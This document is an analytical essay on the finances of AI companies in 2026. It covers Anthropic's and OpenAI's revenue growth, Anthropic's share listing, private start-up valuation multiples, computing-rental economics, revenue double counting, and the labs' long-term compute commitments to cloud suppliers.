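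The difference widened over the rest of the year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October, while OpenAI's rose from about $20 billion to about $50 billion. Anthropic accounted for roughly 70% of their combined growth, so statements about how fast "the labs" are growing describe Anthropic much better than OpenAI.

Few people expected this much revenue. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected the two labs to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the labs had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

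Anthropic's earlier projections to investors were also cautious. They showed revenue reaching $70 billion in 2028, according to Futurum Group. Anthropic's run rate passed that level in the autumn of 2026, although a $70 billion run rate is easier to reach than $70 billion in sales over a full year.

These errors are evidence against the idea that the labs' revenue was mostly hype, but they don't show that the labs' shares are cheap, because investors have seen the same growth and raised their valuations. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and its valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing. Today's share prices depend on forecasts for 2030 and later, which nobody can check yet.

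### What investors think the labs are worth

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Three weeks earlier, before the third-quarter results came out, Tully had given an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. The company's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, but a week later Parekh put it at about $1.2 trillion. A lower share price and a narrower count of the company's shares may together explain that difference.

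OpenAI has no market price, and its last widely listed valuation is the $852 billion in Kiplinger's October table. In early December it was aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a private share sale, a target it had already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, the $1.5 trillion price requires 2030 revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion, or seven to nine times the run rate of October 2026. The accounts support PitchBook's margin assumption, but accounts for 2026 cannot confirm revenue in 2030.

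### Sound revenue or the weak point?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argues that AI is probably not a bubble, because the leading labs' sales are real and growing fast, and customers want more computing power than anyone can supply. He considers this an important difference from the unused fibre of the 1990s.

Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, holds almost the opposite view. He argues that the labs spend more on their models than customers pay for them, and that many of those customers are start-ups that lose money themselves. Yet cloud companies, data-centre builders and lenders rely on the labs to pay for computing for years to come. If Zitron is right, the other companies depend on labs that are financially weak, and a bubble could not be limited to those other companies.

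Anthropic's accounts support Zitron's view of the cost of the models for 2025 but not for 2026. In early 2025 the company spent far more on computing than it earned. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue covered all its computing, including training, with 42% left over. The $5.0 billion of short-term computing also fits Wildeford's view. A company with idle chips would have no reason to rent more at a high price, so Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity.

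Zitron's argument about dependence is harder to dismiss. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than one quarter's sales. Anthropic had promised to spend $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, nearly all of it on computing.

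If Anthropic's sales fell by 36%, as Cisco's did in 2001, its annual revenue would drop from about $68 billion, at the third-quarter rate, to about $43 billion. The promised spending would still be about $70 billion, and other costs, excluding the donation charge, would be about $23 billion, leaving a shortfall of roughly $50 billion a year. Anthropic held $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover that shortfall for more than two and a half years, and it has since raised more by listing its shares. This estimate is rough because the company could cut other costs or resell some computing, and because its promised payments grow in later years.

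Anthropic would thus be more like Amazon in 2000, which had raised money just before the market turned, than like eToys. Its suppliers would be less secure, because even if Anthropic paid every bill, they would lose the growth in orders they are building for.

OpenAI fits Zitron's description much better. At its third-quarter rate, it would lose about $44 billion a year even if demand didn't fall, so it needs investors to keep funding it. An industry-wide funding shortage would hurt OpenAI almost as badly as a small start-up.

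OpenAI's losses also affect Anthropic. As long as investors pay for them, OpenAI can charge low prices and force Anthropic to do the same. If the money ran out, Anthropic might gain customers and be able to raise its prices, much as Amazon benefited when other online shops closed. Anthropic's shares could still fall, at least for a time, because investors would probably want a higher return for holding them after seeing OpenAI run short of money.

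## What funding rounds and accounts show about other AI companies

Most other AI companies are private and publish no accounts. Outsiders learn about them from funding rounds, revenue milestones the companies announce, and investors' surveys. Almost none of this is audited, and much of it comes from people who own shares in the companies. It is weaker evidence than Anthropic's prospectus, but it allows a rough comparison of prices.

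### A hundred private companies

The broadest recent list is the AI 100, which the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners and the technology newsletter Newcomer published on 12 November 2026. Bessemer gains when investors think well of AI start-ups. The two picked the private companies they considered most promising, weighing revenue, valuation, market share and "people and culture", so a company in trouble was unlikely to be included.

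The companies are worth $3.6 trillion in total, and labs account for $1.974 trillion of that. Buchanan gives the median value as $9.3 billion. On average, investors paid 57 times run-rate revenue. Run-rate revenue had grown by an average of 480% in a year, and by a median of 275%.

A year earlier, the average multiple on Bessemer's previous list of private software companies was 20 overall and 24 for the AI companies on it, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *The Cloud 100 Benchmarks Report 2025* (2025). The overall average peaked at 34 in 2021. Part of the jump to 57 comes from the change of list, because the AI 100 leaves out many slower-growing software companies.

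The figure of 57 must be an average of the companies' separate multiples, in which a small start-up counts as much as OpenAI. If it were their combined value divided by their combined revenue, a value of $3.6 trillion would imply revenue of $63 billion, which is less than Anthropic's run rate alone of $80 billion. An average of multiples can be misleading. If one company is worth $10 billion on revenue of $500 million and another is worth $1 billion on revenue of $10 million, their multiples are 20 and 100, which average 60, but an investor who bought both would pay only 22 times their combined revenue.

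Buchanan argues that growth makes the prices more reasonable. He divides 57 by 4.8, the average growth rate, and compares the result, 12, with the older list's multiple of 20, which he doesn't adjust for growth. A consistent method is to divide every valuation by next year's sales, assuming that last year's growth repeats. The table uses this method, with You and Bye's figures for OpenAI and the $1.5 trillion listing price for Anthropic.

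| | Sales multiple | Growth in a year | Multiple of next year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100, at its average growth | 57 | 480% | 10 |
| AI 100, at its median growth | 57 | 275% | 15 |
| Cloud 100, 2025 | 20 | 55–100% | 10–13 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 21 | about 210% | 7 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 19 | about 1,100% | 2 |

By this measure, the AI 100 companies cost about as much as their predecessors and more than either leading lab. Anthropic's figure is unrealistic, because another year of growth at the same rate would take its run rate to almost $1 trillion. Its run rate rose 23% between July and October, an annual rate of about 130%. At that slower pace, its listing price is 8 times next year's sales. This is still below the AI 100's 10 to 15 times, even though that range is calculated with no slowdown in the smaller companies' growth.

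This is some evidence of a price gap, but the valuations are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's comes from a public share sale and nearly all the others come from private funding rounds.

### Why private valuations run high

A start-up sells a new class of shares in each funding round, and the newest class usually has rights that the older ones lack, most commonly the right to get the purchase price back before other shareholders receive anything. The headline valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, with no adjustment for this difference in rights.

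Suppose a company has ten shares and a new investor pays $100 million for one of them, so the headline valuation is $1 billion. That share carries a special right that lets the investor take either a tenth of the price or the first $100 million if someone buys the company. The company has an even chance of selling for $1.5 billion or for $50 million.

| | Good sale | Bad sale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
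| Sale price | $1,500m | $50m | $775m |
| New share receives | $150m | $50m | $100m |
| Nine old shares receive | $1,350m | $0 | $675m |

The new investor paid a fair price, $100 million for a stake worth $100 million on average. But each old share is worth only $75 million, so the whole company is worth $775 million. The headline figure is 29% too high, even though nobody made a mistake or lied.

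*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) applied this reasoning to 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It used a model to value each share class separately, based on the terms in legal filings. The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it.

If the AI 100 valuations are inflated by the same 48%, the true average multiple is about 39, or 7 to 10 times next year's sales. Anthropic's multiple of 8 is within that range, so the correction removes most of the apparent price gap. But the study predates the AI boom, and start-ups that investors are competing to fund may have to offer fewer special rights. The overstatement is also largest for companies likely to be sold at a low price, so an average correction will be too small for some companies and too large for others.

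Totals for the whole private market have the same weakness. In *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和，VC“分散投资”逻辑正在失效*, 鲍 reports that PitchBook values the world's unlisted billion-dollar companies at $5.3 trillion. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the total is about $3.5 trillion, and many of the remaining companies have little to do with AI. The total uses the valuation from each company's latest funding round, however old. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, points out that venture funds can also leave a struggling investment at its old value while raising the value of a successful one.

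The same article says that Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI together would be worth more than $5 trillion, exceeding the combined value of 45 years of technology listings. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts 3,365 American technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025, with a combined value of $4.07 trillion at the end of their first days of trading. But that total is not adjusted for inflation. If each year's value is converted to 2024 dollars using the conversions in Ritter's other tables, the total is about $5.9 trillion.

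The $5 trillion total is also based on values of $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.2 trillion for OpenAI, which neither company had reached. With Anthropic's first-day value and OpenAI's last widely listed valuation, the total for the two companies and SpaceX is about $4.6 trillion. Much of SpaceX's share has nothing to do with AI. The comparison shows how large these companies have become before or at listing, but it provides very little evidence about whether smaller AI companies are overpriced.

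### Application makers

The AI 100 includes 40 application companies worth a combined $629 billion. The list labels Stripe, a payments company, and Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, as AI applications. If the total includes them, together they make up more than a third of it.

Younger application makers are a better test. *How does the market value an AI harness?* (Tunguz, 2026) collects valuations and revenue for several, including Harvey and Legora, which sell software to lawyers, and Sierra and Decagon, which sell AI agents that answer customers' questions.

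| Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Sales multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | $5.0bn, June 2025 | about $75m, June 2025 | 67 |
| Sierra | $10.0bn, September 2025 | $100m, November 2025 | 100 |
| Legora | $5.6bn, April 2026 | $100m, April 2026 | 56 |
| Decagon | about $4.5bn, January 2026 | about $35m, October 2025 | 129 |

These companies are growing so fast that a gap of a few months between the revenue figure and the valuation distorts the multiple. Sierra's revenue figure is two months newer than its valuation, so investors valued it at more than 100 times its revenue at the time. Decagon's revenue figure is three months older than its valuation, so its multiple was probably below 129. Tunguz, a venture investor himself, warns that none of these companies is audited and that outsiders' estimates fill the gaps between announcements.

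Sierra's revenue had been $26 million at the end of 2024, so it was growing about 350% a year. If that growth continued, its $10 billion valuation was 22 times the revenue it would have a year later, well above the multiples for OpenAI and for the AI 100 as a whole. By October 2026, Kiplinger listed Sierra at $16 billion.

A company's sales multiple normally falls as the company grows, because investors have less future growth to pay for. Tunguz found that these companies' multiples had hardly fallen, and several rose in early 2026. *Ranking AI Startups' Valuations, From Anthropic to Perplexity*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Mascarenhas, likewise found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become cheaper relative to revenue over a year, while some start-ups kept high multiples as their revenue rose. Anthropic's multiple fell from 27 in early 2026, by PitchBook's calculation, to 19 at its listing.

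Some application makers are less expensive. Gamma, which makes presentation software, was worth $2.1 billion on annualised revenue of $100 million, according to MarketScale's *AI startups collectively raised $305.6 billion* (2026). That is a multiple of 21, close to OpenAI's. Investors evidently paid several times as much for a dollar of sales at some application makers as at others.

The evidence on gross margins is the weakest in the record because private companies rarely disclose them. Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* discusses Bessemer's figures for the fastest-growing AI start-ups and points to a footnote indicating that many of them have negative gross margins. Those companies spend more on serving customers than they charge them, which makes it easy to grow fast.

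A company with low margins needs much more revenue to justify its valuation. For investors to earn 15% a year, Legora would have to be worth about $14.9 billion in seven years. With a net margin of 20% and a price-earnings ratio of 25, it would need revenue of $3.0 billion, 30 times its April 2026 run rate. But if its gross margin were 25%, it could hardly keep a 20% net margin after paying its programmers and sales staff. With a net margin of 5% and the same price-earnings ratio, it would need revenue of $11.9 billion, 119 times the run rate.

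### Newer model developers

Kiplinger's October table lists Thinking Machines Lab at $45 billion, Project Prometheus at $41 billion and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos backs, works on robotics and other physical technology. Kiplinger also says that some highly valued start-ups have tiny staffs and no product or revenue yet, but does not name them.

Even when a company has no sales, its valuation can be used to estimate the revenue it will need. The three companies are worth $118 billion together, and would have to be worth $314 billion after seven years for their investors to earn 15% a year. With the margin and price-earnings ratio used for Legora's first case, that would require combined revenue of $63 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate in November 2026.

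Most investors in such companies may be buying a small chance of a huge success, since they probably don't expect steady growth to that level. If one of the three became worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, and the other two became worthless, the chance of that success would have to be about 21% to justify the three companies' current valuations. If the companies also had to sell a 30% stake to new investors along the way, the required chance would rise to 30%. Those odds look optimistic for companies that start years behind the leaders, but Anthropic's rise was faster than almost anyone predicted.

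Some newer developers have substantial sales. ElevenLabs, which makes voice models, reached a run rate of $100 million within about two years. The AI 100 puts its valuation at $22 billion, though it has raised only $850 million. As a specialist, it doesn't have to overtake Anthropic to justify that valuation, so it is more like the application makers than Safe Superintelligence.

### Computing-rental companies

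Companies that rent out AI chips have real assets and large revenue, but their accounts are easy to misread. For example, an invented company buys chips for $1 billion, borrowing $800 million of that at 10% interest, and rents them out for $450 million a year. It spends $100 million a year on electricity, buildings and staff.

| Yearly figures | Chips last six years | Chips last four years |
|---|---|---|
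| Revenue | $450m | $450m |
| Running costs | $100m | $100m |
| Wear on the chips (depreciation) | $167m | $250m |
| Interest | $80m | $80m |
| Profit before tax | $103m | $20m |

The company keeps 78% of its revenue before depreciation and interest, which looks like a software company's margin. Its actual profit depends on how long the chips stay useful, which nobody knows in advance. If rents fell by 20%, it would make $13 million a year if the chips lasted six years and lose $70 million if they lasted four.

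Its sales multiple is also misleading because it leaves out debt. If its shares are worth $1 billion, the multiple is 2.2, but a buyer of the whole business would also take on the $800 million of debt and so pay 4 times revenue. Comparing such a company with Harvey or Anthropic on sales multiples alone makes it look much cheaper than it is.

A third problem is double counting. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue 2025* treats the revenue of CoreWeave, the best-known computing-rental company, as coming largely through Microsoft. If a business pays Microsoft $100 for AI computing and Microsoft pays CoreWeave $60 of that to rent chips, the two companies report a total of $160 in revenue, although the business spent only $100. Part of CoreWeave's growth is then Microsoft's growth counted again, and adding up such companies' sales overstates demand.

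A related group of companies runs AI models for other businesses and charges by use. The AI 100 lists valuations of $17.5 billion for Fireworks and $13 billion for Baseten, and Fal raised $1.3 billion in early November. According to 董 in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*, Ev Randle, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, says these companies have signed contracts worth more than $100 million with start-ups. The contracts help them grow fast, but the start-ups may be paying with their investors' money. Yahoo lost a third of its revenue in 2001 because it depended on customers who did the same.

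### Small listed companies

Most of the smaller companies that have followed the leaders into the AI boom are unlisted, unlike their dot-com counterparts, which were mostly listed. Ritter's tables show how much the market for new shares has changed.

| Technology listings | 1999 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 370 | 261 | 34 |
| Median yearly sales, 2024 dollars | $23m | $23m | $90m |
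| Median age in years | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Profitable | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Median sales multiple, end of first day | 43 | 50 | 14 |

A company like Decagon would probably have listed in 1999, but in 2026 it can raise the money it needs privately. The low multiple for 2025 therefore doesn't show that small AI companies are cheap. Ritter's figures also cover all technology companies. They exclude companies whose shares were first sold for less than $5 and those that listed by merging with a cash shell, and these groups might include many of the most speculative companies.

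Older listed companies can still join the boom by changing to an AI-related name or announcing an AI plan. Repeating the 2001 study of dot-com name changes with these companies would show whether investors overpay for the AI label.

A company can have a legitimate reason to relabel itself as an AI company. Handshake, a private company on the AI 100, began as a job board and now sells data for training AI. Investors can judge the change by sales of the new product.

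### The case that these companies cost too much

Mikael Johnsson, whose venture firm Oxx invests in business software, argues in a Fortune commentary that investors have been paying large premiums for AI companies indiscriminately. He objects to investors pricing every start-up as if it were one of the few that will succeed on a grand scale, not to high valuations in themselves.

One of Johnsson's examples is Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it. It raised $330 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion. An investor hoping for a tenfold return needs Lovable to be worth $66 billion, and he counts fewer than ten listed cloud-software companies worth more than $60 billion.

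Investors do not need every company to reach that level. If 27% of the companies bought at Lovable's price returned ten times the money in seven years and the rest returned nothing, investors would still earn an average of about 15% a year. But that return would be hard to achieve across a whole group of highly valued companies. Half of the AI 100 companies are worth at least $9.3 billion each. About 13 of those 50 would have to grow tenfold in value, to at least $93 billion each, if the others failed completely. Fewer would be needed if some of the others were moderately successful, and more if the companies issued new shares along the way.

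Johnsson also distrusts the revenue figures. Start-ups used to calculate annual recurring revenue from subscriptions, but many now include one-off projects and charges that vary with use or results. He thinks that quick sales to individuals may reflect excitement, and that these customers are less likely than large businesses to renew. He puts many AI companies' true gross margins in the low teens to twenties, compared with 70% to 80% for traditional software. He gives no source for this estimate, but it fits Bessemer's footnote.

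Randle answers that a low margin matters less when customers spend far more. A customer that might once have paid a software company $200,000 a year may now pay $20 million, because it is buying work that people used to do. Even if the gross margin fell from 75% to 25%, the company's annual gross profit from that customer would rise from $150,000 to $5 million. Randle regards a high gross margin at an AI application maker as a bad sign, since it suggests that customers aren't using the AI.

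This is a good argument against judging companies by gross margin alone, but one of Randle's examples points the other way. He mentions programmers who each spend $3,000 a month on Claude Code, which is an Anthropic product, so that money goes to a lab. Randle also admits that some AI companies with revenue well above $1 billion have not yet proved that they can serve customers profitably or that their products will stay different from their rivals'.

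Customers are spending more on AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts businesses' spending at $177 billion in 2026, over four times the previous year's market. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its growth figure depends on a low 2025 total of at most $44 billion. Dubach gives four increasingly broad estimates for 2025. The narrowest, which counts only the best-documented revenue, is $63 billion to $73 billion, and the next is $100 billion to $135 billion. The definitions differ, but spending may have grown much less than fourfold. Some of it also goes to the labs, so the total doesn't show what other companies earn.

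Fast growth is not typical of AI companies either. Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* found that AI companies with annualised revenue below $20 million were growing faster than other companies of that size. Above $20 million, the median AI company grew at about the same rate as other companies. Bessemer and Newcomer chose the AI 100 companies partly for their success, so investors who pay similar multiples for an ordinary AI company will probably be disappointed by its growth.

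#### Will the value move to applications?

People who defend the high valuations of application companies also expect profits to move away from the labs. In a Bessemer survey of more than 300 AI companies, 87% expected applications to capture most of the value over time, and 79% expected the leading models to become about equally good within two or three years.

If that happens, application makers can switch to whichever model is cheapest, and their direct costs will fall. Some are already planning for it. In the survey, 57% ran most of their work on the leading labs' closed models, and respondents expected that share to fall to 36% as they adopted open models and ones trained for their own needs.

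But the respondents are AI start-ups, which have an interest in believing this. Cheaper models would help their competitors as much as them, and competition could force them to pass the savings on to customers. The labs can also sell their own applications, as Anthropic did when it launched a legal product that competed with one of its customers. So far investors have not priced in the shift, since labs still make up 55% of the AI 100's value.

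### What buyers, resale markets and listings add

A funding round shows what one keen investor would pay, and other transactions can confirm or contradict that price. Companies that last raised money in 2021 now trade at 59.1% below that round's valuation when existing holders resell their shares, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). Part of that discount would exist even if the companies had done well, because the resold shares are often employees' ordinary shares, which lack special rights.

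Most of the 2021 companies were not AI companies in today's sense, but they are a useful warning. Tunguz notes that investors in 2021 paid 100 times run-rate revenue for some start-ups. He finds the same multiples today with growth about three times as fast, but faster growth supports higher prices only if it lasts.

Ritter's data on public listings allow another comparison. Ritter divides a company's value by its sales over the past twelve months, while the AI 100 uses run-rate revenue. If a company's sales grew steadily by 275% over the year, its sales for that year are only about 55% of its run rate. The AI 100's average multiple of 57 would then be 103 on Ritter's measure, or about 70 after Gornall and Strebulaev's correction, compared with Ritter's medians of 43 in 1999 and 50 in 2000. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a few extreme companies can raise an average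 much more than a median. Even so, private investors seem to be paying at least as much for a dollar of sales as public investors did in the dot-com boom.

Takeovers are harder to interpret. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of the coding start-up Windsurf and hire some of its leaders, which shows that a large company may value a start-up's people without wanting the whole business. SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, and had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. A purchase like this lets the start-up's investors sell out and passes the risk to the buyer's shareholders. Established railways took over new lines in the same way in the 1840s, and their shareholders then bore the losses.

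Investors' opinions of the best start-ups also change quickly. The venture firm Madrona kept only 23 of the 40 companies on its 2025 list a year later, according to its *Introducing the 2026 Intelligent Applications 40* (2026). That is about 58%, up from 33% the year before. Losing a place can make a company's next funding round harder, though it doesn't mean the company has failed.

Money for those rounds is plentiful, but it reaches few companies. Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) reports that AI companies received a record 61% of American venture money in the first quarter of 2026, and that the gap between the top companies and the rest grew. In the first half of the year, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of the total. Three venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, raised almost a third of all new American venture funds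 in that half-year, so a change of mind at a few firms could leave many start-ups short of cash at the same time.

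## How contracts, debt and market reactions tie other AI companies to the labs

Trouble at a lab can spread to other AI companies through their contracts and through a change in their investors' sentiment. Following one payment from the customer to the chipmaker shows the connections most clearly.

### One dollar, counted five times

Suppose a law firm pays $1 to an application maker.

1. The application maker spends 75 cents of it on a lab's models, which it buys through a large cloud company's marketplace.
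2. The cloud company keeps 12 of the 75 cents as its fee.
3. The lab spends 44 cents on computing from the same cloud company.
4. The cloud company doesn't own enough chips, so it pays a computing-rental company 26 cents for the use of some.
5. The rental company's chips lose 10 cents of their value while they do the work. Over the life of the chips, this is the part that goes to the chipmaker.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the others | Left |
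|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Lab | $0.75 | $0.56 | $0.19 |
| Cloud company | $0.56 | $0.26 | $0.30 |
| Computing-rental company | $0.26 | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Chipmaker | $0.10 | – | $0.10 |
| Total | $2.67 | | $1.00 |

Together, the five companies report $2.67 of revenue, although the law firm spent only $1. Each figure is correct, but adding them up counts some of the money five times. The last column avoids this by subtracting what each company passes on.

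Two of the amounts are based on Anthropic's real figures, and the rest are invented. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar customers spent on Anthropic's models through them in 2025. Computing costs equaled 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

In practice, the rental company has to buy its chips up front rather than pay for them 10 cents at a time. The hypothetical rental company in the previous section bought $1 billion of chips to earn $450 million a year, so earning 26 cents a year takes about 58 cents of chips. The chipmaker records all 58 cents in the year of the sale, so its revenue depends on how fast its customers are expanding. A rental company that starts with 100 chips and expands by 40% buys 40 more. If it expands by 20% the next year, it buys only 28, so the chipmaker's sales fall by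 30% even though AI use is still growing.

### Who loses when a link breaks

If the law firm cancels, the application maker loses $1 of revenue but no longer buys 75 cents of model use, so it is only 25 cents worse off. The lab loses the 75 cents. If the lab has promised to pay for computing whether it uses it or not, it still owes the cloud company 44 cents. Usage-based charges let a company pass part of a loss on to its supplier, while a fixed commitment leaves that part with the company that made the commitment, as long as it can pay.

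When an application maker fails, its investors lose their money, but the lab may sell directly to some of its customers. When a lab fails, the cloud company keeps the chips and has to find another customer to rent them, probably for less. When a rental company fails, its lenders suffer first. They may take over the chips and rent them out cheaply, which would also lower the rents its competitors can charge. The chipmaker has already been paid for past sales but loses future ones.

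Debt makes a rental company fragile even if it keeps most of its customers. If a lab that rents half of the invented company's chips stops paying, revenue falls from $450 million to $225 million. After running costs of $100 million and interest of $80 million, the company has $45 million left. If it has to repay its $800 million of debt in five yearly instalments of $160 million, it is $115 million short.

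### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing, came to $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026. In the next amendment, eight days later, they came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The firmest part is the minimum spending that Anthropic has promised to three cloud companies, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out:

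| Supplier | Minimum spending | Contract ends | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | June 2033 | $6.7bn |

These minimums total $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel a contract only if the supplier seriously breaks it or, in Microsoft's case, for capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

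Other commitments are less binding than the total suggests. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. From early 2027, either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, both agreements would be over by about the end of June 2027, and it would have paid roughly $22 billion, at $3.1 billion a month from December. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts conditional or cancellable commitments at $213.8 billion, which leaves about $680 billion in firmer commitments.

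The total also excludes Anthropic's agreement to buy more computing on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. With that included, Anthropic's commitments exceed $1 trillion.

About half of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030. After the first twelve months, these payments average about $117 billion a year. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to pay them, three times its annualized third-quarter sales. That increase is modest compared with its growth in 2026, but if sales stopped growing, Anthropic would be in serious trouble within a few years.

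Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short of expectations. This is sensible if the forecasts are good, but it leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome. Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then. Its non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments were only $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to 龙.

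The cloud companies count these contracts in their backlog, the work customers have ordered but not yet received. Sean calculates that Anthropic accounts for about 19% of the $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon can't record this as revenue until it delivers the computing, and delivery may be late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule.

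### How much depends on a few customers

In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. The Information reported that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both sell coding tools that let users choose between several labs' models, so they could quickly move a lot of spending to another lab. If the guess was right, one of these customers, Cursor, now belongs to SpaceX, which owns a rival lab and also rents computing power to Anthropic.

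Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest buyers, none of which provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But it now relies more on the cloud companies' marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The cloud companies collect the money from the final customers. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

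The same companies compete with Anthropic and can see its prices and contract terms. Anthropic warns that this could influence how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch between its fixed bills and its customers' freedom to leave. Kahn reports that it offers large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. Such contracts would move some of the risk to the customers, including any application makers that accept them. An application maker with a fixed bill would lose more than 25 cents when the law firm leaves.

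### OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave

OpenAI's spending commitments are larger relative to its revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. In the same month, CoreWeave said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. Spread evenly, the Oracle contract alone would cost $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run-rate revenue of about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026.

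OpenAI can pay such bills only if its sales grow a lot or investors make up the difference. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, less than half of the total of about $280 billion it expects to lose by 2030, according to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*.

The data centre at Abilene, Texas, shows how several companies can depend on one lab's payments. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, is building it for Oracle, which leases it to OpenAI. Zitron (2026), citing unnamed sources, says in *Concentration Risk* that at most four of the eight buildings were working in September. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe Crusoe rent. If Oracle refused to pay, Crusoe's financial backers would be next to bear the loss.

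Andy Wu, who teaches strategy at Harvard Business School, similarly said in Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* that several of OpenAI's suppliers had raised money to build data centres based on its promises, and would be in trouble if its revenue grew too slowly. Even fast growth in AI can be too slow for these suppliers, because they built for faster growth.

Microsoft's position is different because OpenAI is already paying it. About 81% of what OpenAI spent directly on serving customers in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Microsoft's revenue would soon be affected if OpenAI had to cut spending.

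### Suppliers that invest in their customers

By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more.

Such investments can make demand look stronger than it is. If a cloud company invests $10 in a lab and the lab spends the $10 on the cloud company's computing, the cloud company reports $10 of revenue although no one outside the two companies has bought anything. The cloud company's stake in the lab may be worth the $10, but the revenue isn't evidence that people want AI.

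At Anthropic, this loop explains only a small part of the spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. The $28 billion from Amazon and from Google's March purchase is about a fifth of that, although counting Google's earlier investments would increase the share. More importantly, Anthropic's sales in 2026 have more than covered its computing costs, whereas OpenAI could not have paid all its costs from sales.

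A loan from the chip designer Broadcom comes closer to what Lucent did for Winstar in the dot-com boom. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it money for the rent. The notes total $42 billion and carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). For every $100 it borrows for rent, Anthropic will owe $154 after five years. If Anthropic couldn't repay, Broadcom would lose both the loan and the customer. But Anthropic has large cash reserves and is in much better financial health than Winstar was.

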